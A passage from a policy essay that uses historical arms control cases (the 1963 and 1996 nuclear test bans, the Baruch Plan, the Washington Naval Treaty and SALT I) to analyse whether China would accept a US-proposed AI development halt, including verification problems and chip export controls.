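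A fairer test would be a US government offer to stop American and Chinese development on the same date, with the same inspections for both countries and no new measures to slow China. This would remove Xiang's objection and some of Guo's, but it would still freeze the American lead in models, and equal rules alone would not narrow the gap in chips. Neither Guo nor the commerce ministry said anything in September that indicates whether Beijing would consider those terms equal.

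## Nuclear test bans: why China refused in 1963 and signed in 1996

China has been offered the same rules as stronger rivals before. In 1963 it refused a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and tested its first bomb the next year. In 1996 it signed a treaty that banned every nuclear explosion. By then the United States had carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Both times, Chinese officials or scientists complained that the ban would preserve the lead of the countries ahead, so that complaint alone can't explain why China's answer changed.

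### A ban that came before the bomb

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963. Six days later, China called instead for all countries to destroy their nuclear weapons, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Premier Zhou Enlai then proposed first steps in a letter to the world's heads of government, printed in Peking Review (1963). They included closing all military bases on foreign soil and ending all nuclear tests, underground ones too. These terms would have required the United States to give up a great deal and China very little.

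On 7 August Wang Bingnan, China's ambassador in Warsaw, explained the refusal to his American counterpart. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), Wang argued that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to consolidate their monopoly. He said the United States could go on making bombs and testing them underground, while countries without bombs would be constrained. He also objected that a few powers had settled the matter without China.

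China had little reason to rely on another country's nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had stopped helping China build a bomb in 1959, and the treaty deepened the split between the two countries, according to the National Security Archive (2003). China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In a statement that day, the Chinese government (1964) again called the treaty "a big fraud" and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

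China still refused to join the treaty after it had a bomb. In June 1966 the Communist Party's newspaper reported that an American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in connection with the treaty. China replied that it would not join under any circumstances, as Papers Past's *Limited Test Ban* shows. China then had only a few bombs and no missile that could reach the United States, and it still relied on tests in the atmosphere, which the treaty banned.

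### Finishing a warhead first

China began preparing for a complete test ban ten years before it signed one. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis, 2004) traces these preparations to two senior weapons scientists, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min. They thought the United States was learning less and less from each test and could agree to stop whenever politics required. In April 1986 they asked the Party's Central Committee to speed up testing so that China could finish a smaller warhead before a ban, and the committee agreed.

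The timing of the tests fits this plan closely. China resumed testing in June 1987 after a 30-month pause. In October 1993 it carried out the first full-scale test of a warhead for the DF-31, a new mobile missile for which its older warheads were too large and heavy (Kulacki 2025, *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*). That same month it promised to conclude a test ban treaty "no later than 1996". Early in 1994 Chinese officials indicated that five or six tests remained. China carried out six more, the last on 29 July 1996, and announced a moratorium the same day.

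Gill and Medeiros (2000) calculate in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China carried out those six tests in 25 months. At its average pace since 1964, it would have carried out about three in that time.

Chinese negotiators told Lewis that they had instructions not to accept a ban before 1996. Until then they held on to demands that other countries were sure to reject, such as an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and an American promise of no first use. Gill and Medeiros think these demands gave China more time to test. Lewis thinks they caused no delay in the end, because the United States did not agree to ban even the smallest explosions until August 1995. All three agree that China dropped its main demands once the test series was nearly over.

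The United States had carried out its last test in September 1992. China ran eight tests after that, the first later the same month. They barely changed the ratio of American to Chinese tests, but they gave China the warhead it wanted.

### Whether China had enough

The test schedule explains why China signed in 1996, but not why China was satisfied with one more warhead design. Lewis argues that Chinese leaders thought a small number of warheads would deter a nuclear attack, however many the other side had. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed the early weapons programme, wrote that China needed "the minimum means of reprisal". When Lewis was writing, China deployed about 80 warheads and kept them in storage, off alert.

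*China and the CTBT Negotiations* (Zou, 1998) supports this. Zou, a military officer in China's delegation to the talks, gave several reasons for signing, including that China already had "an effective nuclear force for self-defense".

China still gave something up by signing the treaty. American intelligence agencies judged that China would need more tests to build a lighter, more efficient warhead, and that without them it was unlikely to put several warheads on one mobile missile. A government that judged its arsenal by how each design compared with America's would have had good reason to keep testing.

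China's leaders signed the 1996 treaty even though some Chinese experts thought it would preserve the leading nuclear powers' advantage. According to Gill and Medeiros, people in the weapons programme argued that China was "not technically ready", partly because American missile defences might one day stop a small Chinese attack. Sun (1997), in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, concluded that the ban would constrain China more than it would constrain the other nuclear states. In 2002 Kulacki heard a Chinese weapons scientist tell colleagues that the superpowers had wanted the treaty to lock in their advantage.

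### Pressure and standing

Gill and Medeiros give more weight to diplomacy. After France finished its last series of tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had frozen its grants to China in 1995, and three Central Asian governments near the test site had protested. China's Foreign Ministry argued that the country's image as a responsible power was at stake, and that a treaty would help create the peaceful conditions China needed for economic growth. When the government announced its moratorium, it called the decision partly a response to "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

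Lewis doubts that pressure was decisive. Japan's grants were a small part of its aid to China. In February 1994, well before the pressure peaked, American officials wrote that they were unlikely to talk China out of its next test, and that there was evidence it planned to stop in 1996 anyway. If China had only wanted to end the criticism, it could have announced a moratorium without accepting a treaty that allowed foreign inspections.

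China also bargained hard over those inspections in the final weeks. According to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute, China objected to letting countries demand an inspection based on their own intelligence, because the United States and Russia had much better means of collecting it. In August 1996 China accepted the use of such intelligence in return for a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve each inspection, up from 26 in the previous draft. A halt that relied on satellites and intercepted communications to find hidden data centres would probably raise the same objection.

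Pressure may well explain why China signed a treaty instead of simply stopping its tests, and it must have helped the Foreign Ministry in its argument with the weapons scientists. But it doesn't explain a test schedule that began in the 1980s. Even Gill and Medeiros think China's leaders had probably decided in principle by 1993 to sign.

Comparing 1963 with 1996 can't show how much China's international standing mattered to its decision, because in between China had both acquired a deterrent and gone from near isolation to trading with most of the world. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016), China's chief negotiator describes decades of sanctions and encirclement. A government under that pressure had less to lose from foreign disapproval.

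### Whether the limit bound the United States

The 1963 treaty let the United States continue testing underground, while the 1996 treaty banned all tests by everyone. The United States had originally wanted the 1996 treaty to allow nuclear explosions equivalent to up to four pounds of explosive. The other nuclear states objected because they lacked the data and expertise to learn much from such small tests. Chinese experts had argued before the talks that even low-yield tests could have great military significance, according to notes published by the Federation of American Scientists.

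China also insisted that the treaty take effect only when every country capable of testing had joined, including India, Pakistan and Israel. The final text requires 44 named countries to ratify it. China signed on 24 September 1996, second, after the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. The US Senate refused to, and Sha (2014), in *US can untie the nuclear knot*, argued that this was why China had hesitated. He was sure China would ratify if the United States did. He also thought Washington's real aim had always been overwhelming nuclear superiority. Yet two years later he told Heilmann that the treaty had stopped the five main nuclear states from competing to improve their weapons. He evidently valued a limit on the leading nuclear power even though he suspected its motives.

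The treaty has therefore never entered into force, and the ban depends on both countries continuing to choose not to test. The United States has accused China of testing in secret, and China says it is keeping to its moratorium (TWZ, *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*). By waiting for the US to ratify first, China has avoided a firmer legal commitment than the US has made.

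### The limits China went on refusing

China did not accept every nuclear limit proposed after the test ban. The next proposal was to stop producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. China had already stopped making plutonium for weapons around 1990. Lewis cites an American estimate that it had 1.7 to 2.8 tons, enough for 400 to 900 warheads, though he suspects the true figure was lower.

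In January 1999 the United States announced a large increase in spending on missile defence. Two months later China began to insist that any talks on weapons material be accompanied by talks on preventing an arms race in space. The disagreement blocked negotiations for years. In 2003 China accepted a compromise, but the United States did not. China's behaviour suggests that how many warheads it needed depended on how many the United States might be able to shoot down.

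China has also refused to negotiate over the size of its arsenal. In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration asked it to join talks with the United States and Russia. China declined, saying that its arsenal was far smaller. It had a few hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia each had several thousand.

China had long held that position. In the early 1980s it was willing to consider joining arms talks once the superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988, Gill and Medeiros note, it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts without giving a figure. A friend of Sha's, a Sri Lankan diplomat, once urged China to set an example by disarming first. Sha replied that the superpowers should go first and that China, France and Britain would follow.

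| Proposed limit | China's position at the time | China's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | No bomb | Refused |
| The same treaty, 1966 | A few bombs, no missile able to reach the US | Refused |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | A working deterrent and a new small warhead | Signed, has not ratified |
| End to making weapons material, from 1999 | A small arsenal, with US missile defences planned | Set conditions, accepted a compromise in 2003 |
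| Three-way talks, 2019–20 | A few hundred warheads against several thousand each | Refused |

China's refusal in 1963 and its signature in 1996 make more sense if we distinguish being behind from lacking a minimum capability. China was far behind in both years, but by 1996 it could retaliate. The test ban also let it keep every warhead it had, whereas talks on reductions might have required it to give some up.

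Suppose that in the earlier worked example there is no risk of catastrophe, and a freeze is worth only 10 to a state with no deterrent, the same as falling far behind. Racing can't leave that state worse off than the freeze would, so it refuses the freeze if it has any chance of overtaking. A deterrent makes second place much safer. If that raises the value of the freeze to 60, the state accepts unless it thinks its chance of overtaking is above 56%.

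The minimum can change, however. China has several times as many warheads today as the 80 that Lewis counted. Either its leaders now think deterrence requires more, or they want the extra warheads for some other purpose. A trailing state that accepts a limit because it has enough may change its mind if the leading state's technology improves or if its own ambitions grow.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of a sufficient deterrent

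China's nuclear weapons may already give it a deterrent. A frozen American lead in AI would not by itself stop Chinese missiles from reaching the United States, which would limit what Washington could force China to do. But the deterrent would weaken if the models permitted under a halt helped the United States find mobile launchers or disable Chinese command systems, much as China feared missile defence would weaken it.

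China might also be content with a minimum capability in AI, meaning models that can find most of the flaws in its own software, run its industry without American suppliers, and threaten comparable damage in a cyber conflict. Chinese models that trail American models by four to eight months may be fairly close to this, and nobody can withdraw open-weight models that Chinese users have already downloaded.

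But AI lacks some of the features that made a small nuclear arsenal sufficient. Extra bombs soon add little value. Lewis quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's prediction that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. It is much less clear that the same is true of extra computing power, because a country with seven times as many chips can put far more AI to work in research, industry and its armed forces.

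A deterrent also has to be visible to the other side. A country can test a nuclear bomb to show a rival that it works without making its other bombs less useful, but demonstrating a cyberattack shows the rival which flaw to repair.

The largest difference between the test ban and an AI halt is what would happen if the agreement failed. Kulacki points out that American weapons designers have so much data that they might learn little from another test, while China's could learn a lot. China would therefore gain the most technically if the test ban collapsed, so it could sign without much fear that the United States would break the ban. If an AI halt collapsed, the United States would have more chips with which to restart. If it then built a superintelligence that it could control, China's cyber defences, and perhaps even its missiles, might no longer protect China, so China could have "enough"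 AI only while the halt held.

The test ban also worked partly because China's scientists knew they needed a smaller warhead and could estimate how many tests it would take. An AI equivalent might be a reliable domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, or a model that could defend Chinese networks. China could ask for a few years to reach that goal before a halt began. The United States would have to either let the race continue for those years or stop first and wait, as it did with nuclear tests after 1992.

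## Three older limits between unequal rivals: the Baruch Plan, the Washington Naval Treaty and SALT I

The nuclear test bans show how China answered offers of this kind. In three older cases, a great power also had to decide whether to accept a limit while a rival was ahead of it in some important way. The cases differ in what the rival was to give up and when, and in how easily each side could check on the other.

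| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | SALT I, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind | Soviet Union, which had no bomb | Japan, with a smaller fleet | Soviet Union in warheads and bombers, United States in missile launchers |
| What the limit covered | All national bomb-making | Largest warships, at 5:5:3 | Missile launchers |
| What the trailing state would get | American bombs and know-how under international control, at the end | No new American or British bases in much of the western Pacific | More launchers than the United States, and limits on missile defence |
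| Its answer | Abstained, and the plan died | Accepted | Accepted |
| How long it lasted | Never began | 14 years | Five years, then informally until 1986 |

### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and license the rest. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share the know-how, but only after the control system was working and penalties for violations were in place.

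Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe his plan as a complete ban that required every bomb to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The American ambassador in Moscow called this "thoroughly disingenuous" and said the basic issue was inspection (Smith, 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

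Each side proposed that the other take the first risk. Baruch's authority would have surveyed the world's uranium as one of its first tasks, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then left. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time, saying that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic science and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was.

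The order of the steps matters even if both sides like the final result. Suppose secrecy about its atomic sites is worth 10 to the Soviet Union and the removal of American bombs is worth 30. Completing the plan would leave it 20 better off, but if the United States quit after the survey, the Soviet Union would be 10 worse off. It should join only if it thinks the chance of completion is above one in three. If the two countries could exchange secrets for bombs in ten equal steps, a breakdown would never leave the Soviet Union more than 1 worse off. Secrets are hard to trade this way because American planners could not have forgotten the location of a Soviet uranium plant, whereas American factories could have replaced dismantled bombs.

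The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American study on which Baruch based his plan, proposed spreading the authority's reactors and other plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. Baruch kept a version of this idea. The public argument was mostly about his other demand, that no country be able to veto punishments. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the voting rules were.

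On 30 December 1946, the commission voted 10-0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

### Whether Moscow would have refused any plan

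It probably would have, though the evidence is less clear than it first looks. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he seemed not to fear atomic weapons or an arms race, opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and expected to catch up. He thought he had good odds in a race and saw little risk of catastrophe, and in the earlier worked example a state with those views refuses a freeze.

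In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, suggests that he wanted to have a coherent alternative to the American plan and to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly. It doesn't treat the proposal as evidence that he thought agreement was possible or even desirable.

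Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. His reason was that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones. Because that reason rests on distrust of the American offer, it leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had believed it.

Support in Washington was weak too. The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so many officials wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent. They also overestimated how long their lead would last, which left them little reason to bargain it away so early. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but a later American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

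Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, so the Baruch Plan is poor evidence that a better order of steps would have produced an agreement. It is stronger evidence that a trailing state will object to revealing its secrets early in return for later concessions.

China is in a better position than the Soviet Union was, because a halt would let it keep the strong models it already has. MIRI's draft is also fairer than Baruch's plan, since both countries would make their main concessions on the same timetable, though China would have more secrets to reveal. The "strategic balance", which resembles MIRI's suggestion of placing key data centres in third countries, may be the most useful idea to borrow. It would reduce the American head start if a halt collapsed, but American companies would have to build or move data centres abroad.

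There was also no private atomic industry in 1946 for an agreement to disrupt. Companies around the world already depend on AI, so AI would be harder to hand over to an international authority.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for disputes over inspection like the one in 1946. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually be able to find a limit that leaves both better off. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they fail, because a country could prove its compliance by opening itself to inspection. But inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating may also see where it is weak.

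In the model, state B promises not to arm, and state A rewards it for complying. Leaving out the discount for future periods, B keeps its promise if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and A can offer all of it to B as a reward. *G* is B's gain from arming successfully, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

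Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, A has to detect at least a third of the unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20%, A has to detect 88%. So if cheating gets faster, monitoring has to get much better. This is a problem for a long AI halt, because cheating would get faster over time, as in Gan's model.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because B will refuse inspections that reveal so much that A would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if A needs more monitoring than B can safely allow. Zaidi and Dafoe apply this to 1946. Inspectors would have found the Soviet atomic sites, and some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

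Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, so a thorough inspection could have put his life at risk. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how better technology can help with verification. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on more limited inspections. At the gate of one Soviet factory, a sensor could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The equivalent for AI would be a device that reports the size of a training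 run without revealing its code or data.

AI is probably a difficult case under this theory. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be much easier to limit than cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian ship. The same chip can train a banned model or run a permitted chatbot. An inspector in a data centre might also see military work or a company's unpublished methods. Both governments could reduce this risk by keeping secret military work out of the sites they open, but they would then need another way to show that the closed sites were not training anything large.

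The theory offers less guidance on whether a country will accept an unequal limit. In the model, an agreement depends on whether it saves the two sides anything, not on how they divide the savings. So in principle, the leading country could compensate its rival for an unfavourable ratio by conceding something else, as happened in 1922.

### The Washington Naval Treaty: a smaller fleet but a safer ocean

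The treaty of February 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time, known as capital ships. EBSCO gives the totals as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three figures are in the ratio 5:5:3. The countries also scrapped ships they were still building.

Japan had wanted seven tons for every American ten, but the treaty allowed it six. The difference mattered because Japanese planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 10 to 7, just below that threshold, and 1.67 times as strong at 10 to 6.

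Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, was also its navy minister. According to 1914-1918-online, he overruled the protests of naval officers in his delegation, arguing that Japan needed the treaty for its finances and its relations with the United States. In return for the lower ratio, he obtained Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii.

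The ban on fortifications made the ratio tolerable because an American fleet would have had to cross most of the Pacific without a strong base at the other end. If the crossing reduced its fighting strength by a fifth, ten American ships would fight like eight and be only 1.33 times as strong as Japan's six. Japan would then be safer than at 10 to 7 with American bases nearby, where the American advantage would be 1.43. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* goes further, concluding that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific.

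Some Americans complained immediately. An April 1922 article, reprinted in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), argued that Japan had planned to win on strategy from the start and that the quarrel over 6 or 7 was "merely a cloud of dust". But the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had good reason to accept the trade. He believed Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, so he was giving up something the United States was unlikely to build. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, thinks this is typical, and that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made.

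Hughes also knew how little Japan would settle for. The codebreaker Herbert Yardley and his staff in New York had read a cable of 28 November 1921 from Tokyo to its delegates. It told them to press for 10 to 7 and fall back to 10 to 6.5 if necessary. They could accept 10 to 6 only as a further retreat, and should then seek a guarantee that Pacific defences would at least stay as they were. Hughes held out for 10 to 6 and got it. Munson's *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922* considers the conference a case study in successful diplomatic intelligence.

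The cable is the best evidence that Tokyo saw the limit on bases as what it would get in return for accepting the lower ratio. Yardley described the codebreaking in a 1931 memoir, which caused an outcry in Japan and helped the treaty's opponents there present the ratio as an American trick.

Neither side needed inspectors because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers and inspections would have revealed too much. British leaders feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies their forces had, and American officials worried about what Japan would learn of the defences in the Philippines.

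Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to political change in Japan. Officers who had opposed the ratio gained control of the navy after a further treaty in 1930 extended limits to cruisers and other smaller ships. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931, and its plans to expand in Asia gave it more reason to expect a war with the United States. The balance of ships was also about to get worse for Japan. The United States had built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, but in March 1934 Congress authorised it to build up to its limits. In talks that year, Japan asked for the same maximum as the United States and Britain, but they refused.

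The U.S. Naval Institute notes that when naval limitation collapsed in 1936, American and British leaders did not warn of the danger because they were convinced they would win a new arms race. That race ended with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

The Washington Naval Treaty shows that a trailing state will sign an openly unequal limit if the stronger country also accepts limits on how it can use its strength. But the inequality was much smaller than the one in AI. The treaty allowed the United States five tons of warship for every three of Japan's, while the United States now has about seven AI chips for each Chinese one. Distance also doesn't protect China as it protected Japan, since a model running in Virginia can attack a computer in Shanghai as easily as one next door. The nearest equivalent to Article XIX might be a promise not to use AI against certain targets, such as nuclear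 command systems, but that is much harder to check than a ban on building a fortress in Guam.

The end of the Washington Naval Treaty should also concern the United States. Japan accepted a ratio that suited its aims in 1922 and rejected it once those aims had grown. A halt lasting decades would have to survive similar changes in Chinese and American aims.

### SALT I: a freeze on the missiles that satellites could count

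The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
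|---|---|---|
| Silos for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile tubes on submarines in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Either country could add submarine tubes only by retiring older launchers. The United States could reach 710 tubes by giving up 54 old land-based missiles (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The totals would therefore stay much the same, and the Soviet Union would have about 38% more launchers than the United States.

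The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that Chinese companies might accept a coordinated slowdown for the same reason the Soviet Union accepted SALT. According to the post, the Soviets were slightly behind in delivery systems when the talks began, and they preferred a freeze that locked in a small American advantage to a race they might lose badly. But the freeze locked in a Soviet advantage in launchers, as the numbers above show.

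The claim looks better if you count warheads. The agreement did not limit MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can hit separate targets. The United States was fitting them to its missiles, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), apparently an American briefing paper, projected that they would raise the number of warheads on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, from about 1,100 to 2,100. The navy was also putting about ten warheads on each of 496 submarine missiles, which alone would make nearly 5,000, twice the number of Soviet launchers. The agreement also left out long-range bombers, of which the United States had roughly three times as many.

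The Soviet Union was well behind in 1972, but the SALT I agreement did not lock in the American lead in warheads, because it left both sides free to add more. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them soon afterwards. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more weight, so once it had MIRVs, the launcher limits favoured it. By the end of the decade, American planners feared that Soviet warheads could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos.

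The two governments had discussed banning MIRVs in 1970. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. It had been testing MIRVs since 1968, so it would have kept what it had learned while the Soviet Union could not start testing. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up in knowledge. Neither accepted the other's terms, so the Soviet Union turned down an American offer that would have frozen its disadvantage.

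The Soviet Union had also rejected a US proposal in 1964 to freeze both countries' missiles and bombers at their existing levels, when the United States had about four times as many land-based intercontinental missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change from rejection in 1964 to agreement in 1972 to satellites. In 1964 only inspectors could have checked a freeze, and the Soviet Union would not admit them. By 1972 each country could count the other's silos from space, and each promised not to interfere with the other's checks (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet*, 2022).

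Satellites must have helped make the agreement possible. They also help to explain why it counted launchers, since satellite photographs can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. But between 1964 and 1972 the Soviet Union also went from far behind in launchers to ahead. Comparing the two years can't separate the effect of satellites from the effect of this shift, though the shift fits the trailing-power problem very well.

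The United States accepted the unequal numbers because it had no plans to build more land-based launchers. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* argued that the real choice was whether to let the Soviet lead in launchers keep growing, but admitted that the Soviets might have intended to stop anyway. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) uses the Nixon administration's approach to the missile defence treaty to show that governments can seek stability and advantage in the same agreement. The treaty mattered to the Soviet Union too, because it kept American defences from weakening the Soviet deterrent. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

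The Interim Agreement had a five-year term and allowed the two sides to modernise their launchers within set dimensions, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. When it expired in 1977, both governments said they would go on observing it while they negotiated a successor. They signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it, and in 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer follow the SALT limits.

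In AI, large data centres are like missile silos, and better models and training methods are like extra warheads. Satellites can detect a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. If an agreement limited only the number of chips, both countries would work harder to get better models out of the chips they had, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. China might do fairly well in that contest because its developers are used to working with less hardware. But such an agreement would limit the pace of AI development without halting it.

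The United States led in warheads, but the Soviet Union had more launchers and larger missiles. China is behind in both chips and models, so it would have no lead to preserve by freezing them.

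## Proposals to compensate the country that is behind

If a freeze alone gives China nothing worth protecting, the United States could offer something more, most obviously chips. It made a similar concession to Japan in 1922, when it agreed not to build new fortifications on many of its Pacific islands.

### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips in exchange for China's commitment to stronger AI safety measures. In the case of a halt, China would commit to stopping frontier development. Just before the May 2026 summit, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Washington should reject any such deal, as it had in 2024.

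The US and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The talks achieved little. Singer thinks 2026 is different because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab has designed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Singer doesn't argue against a swap at length, but seems to imply that if China has its own reasons to manage these risks, the United States needn't offer China concessions to do so.

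That is convincing for the talks Singer has in mind, on how to test models, because China loses very little by comparing testing methods, whereas a halt would take away its chance to catch up. Singer also dismisses a grand bargain on AI competition as neither realistic nor desirable, so the commentary is little help to anyone who wants a halt and needs China to sign it.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also recommends leaving export controls out of the safety talks. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did so in September when he proposed the system to Chinese officials.

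The case for easing the controls starts from the claim that they are failing. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese authorities would rather use weaker Huawei chips for a while than rely on American ones, because Washington could exploit that dependence. On this account, the controls only help them push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* favours moving away from broad controls and combining competition with cooperation on AI governance. If the controls are failing, the United States would give up little by selling chips and might get something in return.

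But the same argument makes chips poor compensation. If Beijing doesn't want American chips, it won't stop frontier training to get them. Chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because Beijing had become less eager for relief, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that four months later, chips Washington had already licensed were still not moving to China. A Fudan University commentary on the summit described Washington as torn between keeping its lead and letting American companies sell second-tier chips abroad. A Chinese official who shared that view might expect the companies to get their way eventually, and see no reason to accept a halt in exchange for chips.

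Chinese companies clearly want the chips more than their government does, since they rent them abroad and buy them from smugglers, so a large enough sale might still matter. Three million H200s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, would take China from roughly 4 million H100-equivalents to 7 million. The American advantage would fall from about seven to one to about four to one. China could also finish any given training run, including a banned one, in over 40% less time. The US could not get the chips back, although they would wear out within a few years and it could refuse to replace them. Unless inspectors monitored the chips, narrowing the gap this way would make the halt easier to break.

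### Export controls as leverage

Supporters of the chip export controls think China will accept a halt only if racing looks worse, and that the controls help make it look worse. They would lift the controls as part of a treaty but not before, just as a country disarms under an arms control agreement. Bessent made a related point in May, telling CNBC that China would not be having the same discussions if it were the one far ahead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

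In the earlier example with invented numbers, tighter controls lowered the value to China of racing from 55 to 28 and the value of being held in second place by a halt from 40 to 25. Whether China would join a halt depends on when Washington lifts those controls.

| When Washington lifts the controls | Value of racing | Value of the freeze | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28 | 25 | Refuses |
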